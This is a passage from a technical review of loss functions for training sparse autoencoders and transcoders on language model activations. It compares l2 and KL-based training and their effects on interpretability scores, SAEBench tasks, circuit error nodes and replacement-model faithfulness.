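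A drawback of this design is that the SAE needs the gradient whenever it runs, even after training. Computing $g^*$ requires the actual next token, so which latents are active at a position depends on the token that follows it. Taking the absolute value removes information about whether a latent would help or hurt the prediction, but a large gradient still indicates that the model gave the next token low probability. An ordinary TopK SAE has no such information, which makes this design's small advantage in CE loss harder to interpret. The sampled-gradient loss would use gradients only in training, so its encoder would take only the activation as input.

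Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use nearly the same score between training runs to choose which latents to keep. They train an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, rank its most general latents by the size of activation times gradient, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score. The next run starts with the encoder directions of that set frozen and everything else reset. After seven rounds, a stable core of 197 latents remained. Each run minimises ℓ2 error, so the model's predictions determine which latents survive but do not directly influence how the SAE weights its errors.

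### Losses that come close

An earlier proposal did put the gradient in the loss. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah and colleagues suggested adding two terms to the usual ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda\|c\|_1 + \alpha\sum_i |c_i\, d_i^\top g^*| + \beta\,|\delta^\top g^*| .$$

The third term favours having only a few latents with a large estimated effect on the model's loss, and the fourth penalises effects that the reconstruction misses. The fourth term resembles the sampled-gradient loss and also works with stored gradients, but it uses the actual next token and an absolute value instead of a square. The team tried the loss briefly in a one-layer transformer and found that its features and their usual ones were "about equally good", though they did not consider this decisive. A one-layer model is also unlikely to show a benefit, since it has no later layers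 to make the output sensitive in complicated ways.

*Transport Geometry as a Testable Hypothesis?*, a blog post by the pseudonymous mongoobi (2026), proposes evaluating existing SAEs by the average of $(g^{*\top}\delta)^2$. The proposal was motivated by a comparison of SAEs for two small Pythia models. The larger model's SAE explained much more of the variance but did only about as well on CE loss. When the post appeared, the test of whether the new measure predicts CE loss better was unfinished. That test would use the empirical version of the measure, which has the bias described above.

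The nearest alternative with results on a language model, *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026), aims to preserve the predictions of linear regressions on the activations rather than the model's own predictions. It fits regressions that predict a set of targets from the original activations, fits new ones from the reconstructions, and penalises differences between the two sets of predictions. The loss keeps an ℓ2 term because a rotated copy of the activations would support equally good regressions but would be useless to the model's later layers.

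On GPT-2 small, this reduced the differences between the regressions by 10.6% to 11.4% in three pairs of runs, with slightly lower ℓ2 error. The extra term made each SAE update take 21% longer. An SAE can therefore preserve different information without increasing ℓ2 error. The output KL divergence was no worse on average, within the test's margin, but the new SAEs did worse on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Deshpande refits the regressions to each reconstruction, whereas the later layers of a language model are frozen. With random targets and a limit on the number of dimensions instead of sparsity, his loss also keeps components in order of variance, so it would still choose $a$ over $b$ in the earlier example.

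Other methods with similar names address different problems. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains SAEs on a layer's input and output together and penalizes the derivatives connecting their latents, so that each output latent depends on few input latents. It does not weight the reconstruction error. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does reweight that error, but to recover coordinates that respond to a single concept.

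Picozzi reports a geometric correction for dictionary learning that rescales the decoder's updates using the second moments of the latent values. In activations from Pythia-410M with artificial features added, this raised the average similarity between learned and true directions from 0.167 to 0.480. The correction changes how training approaches a minimum of the loss, but the loss still penalises the same errors, so this is not the missing experiment.

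### Transcoders change the target

Transcoders also replace part of SAE training, but they keep the ℓ2 error. Instead of reproducing its own input, a transcoder takes in the input of a feed-forward block and tries to predict the block's output $m$ through a sparse code, usually with the loss

$$\|m - \hat{m}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|c\|_1 .$$

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses transcoders to break the computation of MLP blocks into interpretable parts. A transcoder's latents connect a block's input to its output, whereas an SAE trained on the output describes only that output.

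That is a reason to change the target, but it does not address the choice of metric. The block adds its output $m$ to the residual stream, so a transcoder's error passes to the later layers just as an SAE's would, and the mismatch remains. The sampled gradient would also carry over. Because of this addition, the gradient with respect to $m$ is the same as the gradient with respect to the residual stream just after the block, so one stored vector could serve both a transcoder for the block and an SAE placed after it.

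## Are the resulting features more useful for interpretability?

Training on the KL divergence makes an SAE better at preserving the model's predictions, but researchers rarely want an SAE for that alone. Some want readable latents, which a person can describe after looking at the texts that activate them. Others want latents that support precise interventions, so that changing one alters a single behaviour and leaves the rest of the output alone. An SAE can do well on one of these aims and badly on another. For example, a latent that is active only on French text is easy to describe, but if the later layers don't use its decoder direction, activating it won't change the output. Two latents that each respond to a mix of French and legal text could together preserve the predictions perfectly, but neither would be easy to describe or to use for changing only the language.

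### Can a reader say what the latents respond to?

Braun and colleagues used language models instead of people to test how interpretable the latents were. For each latent, they gave GPT-4 Turbo five of the examples that activated it most strongly and had it write an explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanation to predict the latent's activations on 20 strongly activating examples, and the latent's score measured how well the predictions matched the actual activations. They scored about 200 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and compared the average scores of downstream and local SAEs, once for pairs with similar L0 and once for pairs with similar CE loss increases. Positive differences favour the downstream SAE, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

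| Layer | Similar L0 | Similar CE loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| 6 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| 10 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

The two clear differences, at layers 2 and 6, would remain significant after a conservative correction for making six comparisons. But they appear only when the SAEs are matched on CE loss. At layer 6, both columns use the same downstream SAE, with about 37 active latents per token, while the local SAE has 69 when matched on CE loss and 43 in the other column. The downstream SAE's advantage at this layer therefore arose because the denser local SAE scored lower than the sparser one.

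Which comparison is fairer depends on the question. Matching on CE loss makes sense for a researcher who will accept a certain amount of damage to the predictions, because the predictive loss lets them meet that limit with a sparser SAE, and the sparser SAE was easier to interpret at two of the three layers. Matching on L0 is better for testing whether the loss itself makes latents clearer. That comparison found no difference, though its intervals include differences of up to about 0.08 in either direction.

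It's unclear whether sparsity improved the scores. At layer 10 the downstream SAE is again the same in both columns, and the local SAE goes from 75 active latents to 163, yet the difference in scores hardly changes. McDougall and colleagues also found that a higher L0 had no significant effect on interpretability scores for SAEs on Gemma 3 1B, although latents that were active more often scored slightly lower. That doesn't explain the layer 6 result either, at least on average. Dividing L0 by the number of live latents gives an average activation frequency of about 0.27% of tokens in the denser local SAE and 0.25% in the downstream one.

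The scoring is also lenient, because it uses only strongly activating examples. A latent that activates strongly on recipes and weakly on many unrelated topics could get a high score. McDougall and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a language model has to sort texts that activate the latent from texts that don't.

Braun and colleagues claim in their abstract that end-to-end training does not reduce interpretability. Their scores support this for the downstream SAEs, but they did not compare purely end-to-end SAEs with local ones in this test. Human raters in the study by Olmo and colleagues found end-to-end latents slightly less interpretable than the others.

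### Results on SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because developers of new SAEs mostly compete on the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, where small gains don't necessarily improve results on practical tasks. Karvonen later used SAEBench to evaluate training on the KL divergence. He scored his fine-tuned versions of the published SAEBench SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and the SAEs he had trained from scratch to compare ℓ2 training, full end-to-end training and the two-stage method.

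The table shows the direction of the changes he singles out. The last column compares full end-to-end SAEs with the other SAEs in the from-scratch experiment.

| Task | What it tests | ReLU, fine-tuned | TopK, fine-tuned | Full end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent can identify a known concept | Better | – | – |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as a city's location, but not related facts, such as the language spoken there | Better | Worse | Worse |
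| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off the latents for a concept disables the classifier for that concept | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Unlearning | Whether switching off latents removes knowledge of one subject and spares the rest | – | Worse | – |
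| Feature absorption | Whether a general latent stays silent on some tokens because a more specific one has taken over | – | – | Worse |

ReLU SAEs changed the most. Karvonen suggests that they had more room to improve, because they start with less accurate reconstructions than TopK SAEs and suffer from shrinkage. Probes use only the latents' activations, not the decoder, so the gain in sparse probing means that fine-tuning must have changed what some of the ReLU latents respond to. This is a deeper change than the small corrections to the output that produced much of the improvement in CE loss.

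For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and less consistent. Two of the tasks involve switching off latents for a classifier, and Karvonen's main results switch off 20. When he instead took the best result over several numbers of latents, the gains for TopK SAEs grew, especially with large dictionaries, while ReLU SAEs still got worse. But in the from-scratch experiment, which also used TopK SAEs, fine-tuning modestly lowered the scores on the same two tasks. The setups differed in several ways, including the learning rate schedule and whether the ℓ2 stage used shuffled activations. Because the effect changed sign between these setups, it is a poor basis for choosing a training method.

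### Why did end-to-end SAEs score lower?

The lower scores of the fully end-to-end SAEs are harder to dismiss, because they span four tasks and these SAEs preserved the model's predictions about as well as the others did. Karvonen raises the possibility that they found fundamentally different features. That would fit the evidence that SAEs can achieve a low predictive loss in many ways, though most of this evidence comes from SAEs trained without an ℓ2 term at their own layer, and Karvonen's had one.

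He also suspects the correlated training batches. But the ℓ2 SAEs in this experiment were trained on the same unshuffled batches, so the batches can explain the gap only if they hurt training more with the KL loss than with the ℓ2 loss.

One possible cause is that balancing the two terms gives the KL divergence a new weight in every batch. With one text per batch and an ℓ2 error of 2.0, a text with a KL divergence of 0.1 nats gets a weight of 20, and one with 0.01 nats gets a weight of 200. Training then puts the most weight on texts where the SAE already preserves the model's predictions well. In a larger batch, all the texts would share one weight.

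Karvonen tested batch size only for fine-tuning. Raising it from 2 sequences to 32 made minor, insignificant differences to the SAEBench scores, which counts somewhat against the batch-size explanation. However, these SAEs had already learned their latents from shuffled activations and were fine-tuned for 25 million tokens, whereas full end-to-end training started from random weights and lasted 20 times as long.

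A third possibility is that the benchmarks underrate end-to-end SAEs. Karvonen points out that they favour concepts that people find easy to separate, while the model may use more entangled ones. An end-to-end SAE could then describe the model's computation more faithfully and still score lower. This is most plausible for the two classifier tasks, because a classifier trained on activations can pick up information that the model never uses, and an SAE that correctly omitted it would have no latent to switch off. The explanation is less convincing for RAVEL, which scores the model's own answers. But people still choose which facts RAVEL treats as separable, and if the model stored a city's country and language together, no faithful SAE could separate them.

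Further experiments could separate these explanations. If full end-to-end training with 32 or more texts per batch closed the gap, correlated batches would be the cause. If it didn't, researchers could train both kinds of SAE on a small model whose intermediate steps are already known, such as one built to carry out a particular algorithm. If the end-to-end latents tracked those steps better than the ℓ2 latents but still scored lower on tests like SAEBench's, the benchmarks would be the problem. Worse tracking would mean that the features are the problem.

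### Error nodes in circuits

The case for a predictive loss is strongest in circuit analysis, which traces how latents in one layer affect later latents and finally the output. Karvonen's example is the work of Marks and colleagues in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). The researcher picks a number $m$ to explain, such as the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are" after a certain phrase. The activation is exactly the sum of the SAE's output and whatever the SAE missed:

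$$h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i c_i\, d_i - \delta .$$

Here $c_i$ is the value of latent $i$, and $\delta = \hat h - h$ is the error as before. To first order, latent $i$ contributes $c_i\, d_i^\top \nabla m$ to the result, and the part of $h$ missing from the reconstruction contributes $-\delta^\top \nabla m$. Marks and colleagues include this missing part in the circuit as an error node, so its contribution is counted even though the node has no interpretation.

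Suppose the difference in logits is 3.0 and three latents contribute 1.2, 0.6 and −0.3. The error node contributes the remaining 1.5, so half of the behaviour is unexplained. According to Karvonen, the error node is often among the most important contributors in practice. Braun and colleagues cited this as one reason to suspect the ℓ2 loss.

A predictive loss acts almost directly on the error node's contribution to $m$. If $m$ is the log-probability of a token, this contribution is $-g^\top\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient from the sampled-gradient loss. Its average square over tokens drawn from the model is twice the local KL divergence, so lowering the KL divergence shrinks the contribution for tokens that the model considers likely. It helps much less when $m$ involves an unlikely token. If "are" has a probability of 0.001 and the SAE's error lowers its logit by 1, the KL divergence is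 under 0.001 nats, but a logit difference involving "are" changes by 1.

A small error node also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. In the earlier example of recall and copying, the model was recalling, with an activation of $(2,0)$. An SAE that returns $(0,2)$ has an error of $(-2,2)$. Because the gradient is $(1,1)$, the error node contributes zero, even though the latents wrongly indicate copying. An SAE that returned $(1.5, 0)$ would leave 0.5 in the error node, but its latents would correctly indicate recall.

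Circuits also include connections between latents at different layers. The KL divergence penalises an error that distorts a later latent only if the error also changes the model's output. The downstream reconstruction loss should help more here, because it penalises changes to the activations from which later SAEs compute their latents. No circuit-level comparison of the two losses on SAEs seems to exist.

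Explanations that use SAE features are incomplete partly because of SAE error, and partly because a person can follow only a small circuit, which leaves out much of the model's behaviour. Faithfulness measures the share of the behaviour that remains when researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average value. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpret in detail have a faithfulness of only 0.21. KL training might help indirectly, because an SAE that preserves the predictions with half as many active latents could allow a smaller circuit for the same behaviour.

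### Replacement models

Ameisen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, replace the model's feed-forward blocks with cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's feed-forward block and all later ones. Karvonen says such a replacement model matches the original on around 50% of outputs, even for fairly simple behaviours, and he expects KL training to improve this.

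*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a local replacement model for studying a single prompt. This model freezes the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors, and adds an error node at every position and layer. With the errors included, its output on that prompt is identical to the original model's. The replacement score is one way to judge the result. It is roughly the share of influence from input to output that passes through latents rather than error nodes.

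Because these latents write to several layers, they can skip steps in the original model's computation, and a predictive loss doesn't prevent this. Suppose the original model works out at layer 3 that a city is in Texas, and at layer 8 uses this to find the state capital. A latent at layer 3 could write both results, and the second step would then be missing from the circuit. The output would be the same, so the KL divergence would not penalise the shortcut. A loss on the output of each block might not either, because the latent can supply the correct output at layer 8.

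### Do KL-trained components give more faithful circuits?

There is little direct evidence. Karvonen ran no tests on circuits. McDougall and colleagues compared circuits on Gemma 3 1B by counting the latents needed to account for a given share of the influence on a prediction. Cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer ones, but the comparison doesn't separate components with KL fine-tuning from those without it.

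Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire ran the closest test in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They trained single-layer and cross-layer transcoders on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, some on the ℓ2 error and others on the KL divergence of the output. The KL runs replaced one layer at a time, gave every transcoder the original model's activations as input, or let each transcoder receive the errors of those before it.

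Bushnaq and colleagues used the transcoders as a comparison for their own method, adversarial parameter decomposition, which splits up the model's weights instead of its activations. They report that their method is more robust than end-to-end methods when training and evaluation conditions differ, for example when a transcoder trained on clean inputs is used in a full replacement model, where errors accumulate. The result suggests that KL-trained transcoders are fitted to their training conditions, as end-to-end SAEs on GPT-2 small seemed to be. But it concerns output reconstruction, so it doesn't show whether KL training makes circuits more or less faithful.

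Their own method also trains on the KL divergence, but with a much stricter requirement. For each input, it identifies the parts of the weights that the model needs. The output must stay close to the original when any combination of the other parts is switched off, fully or partly, including combinations optimised to do the most damage. After training, the KL divergence was 0.24 nats in tests with random combinations and 0.93 nats with adversarial ones.

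Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, who had earlier proposed end-to-end SAEs, explain that training directly on the output with only the needed parts in place would have made an almost perfect score trivial to get, without showing that they had captured more of the computation. This is a notable change of standard from two of the method's originators. The same worry applies to any SAE whose main evidence of quality is a low KL divergence after it is spliced into the model.

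### How much of the output does an SAE need to preserve?

Some interpretability researchers doubt that an SAE should preserve every output probability, since shifts in probability among wrong tokens are often noise. However, when a model is confidently wrong, its wrong answer may be what a researcher wants to understand. The KL divergence is a compromise between these concerns, but nobody has yet established how much of it is noise.

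For some uses, the reconstruction hardly matters. A monitor that detects when a model discusses explosives might read a single latent without splicing the SAE's reconstruction into the model. The latent only needs to be active on the right texts, so the SAE could work well for this even if splicing in its reconstruction would add 0.3 nats of loss. Reconstruction matters more in circuit analysis, because the part of the activations that the SAE leaves out may contain the answer.

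An SAE's purpose also determines whether it should keep information that the model represents but hardly uses. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues found a region of the dictionary map with 91 local latents and 18 downstream ones, many of which seemed to track positions late in a text. They could not confirm that the downstream SAE represents position in less detail. If it does, it would be worse for studying what the model encodes and perhaps better for studying what drives the model's predictions.

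The average KL divergence can also stay low when splicing in the SAE destroys a rare behaviour. If the behaviour occurs on one token in 10,000 and losing it adds 5 nats each time, the average rises by only 0.0005 nats. The problem may be worse in stronger models. If a small part of a model's computation is enough for most ordinary predictions, an SAE could drop much of the rest and still have a low average KL divergence. Researchers can check for this by splicing in the SAE and testing whether the model still shows the behaviour they want to explain.
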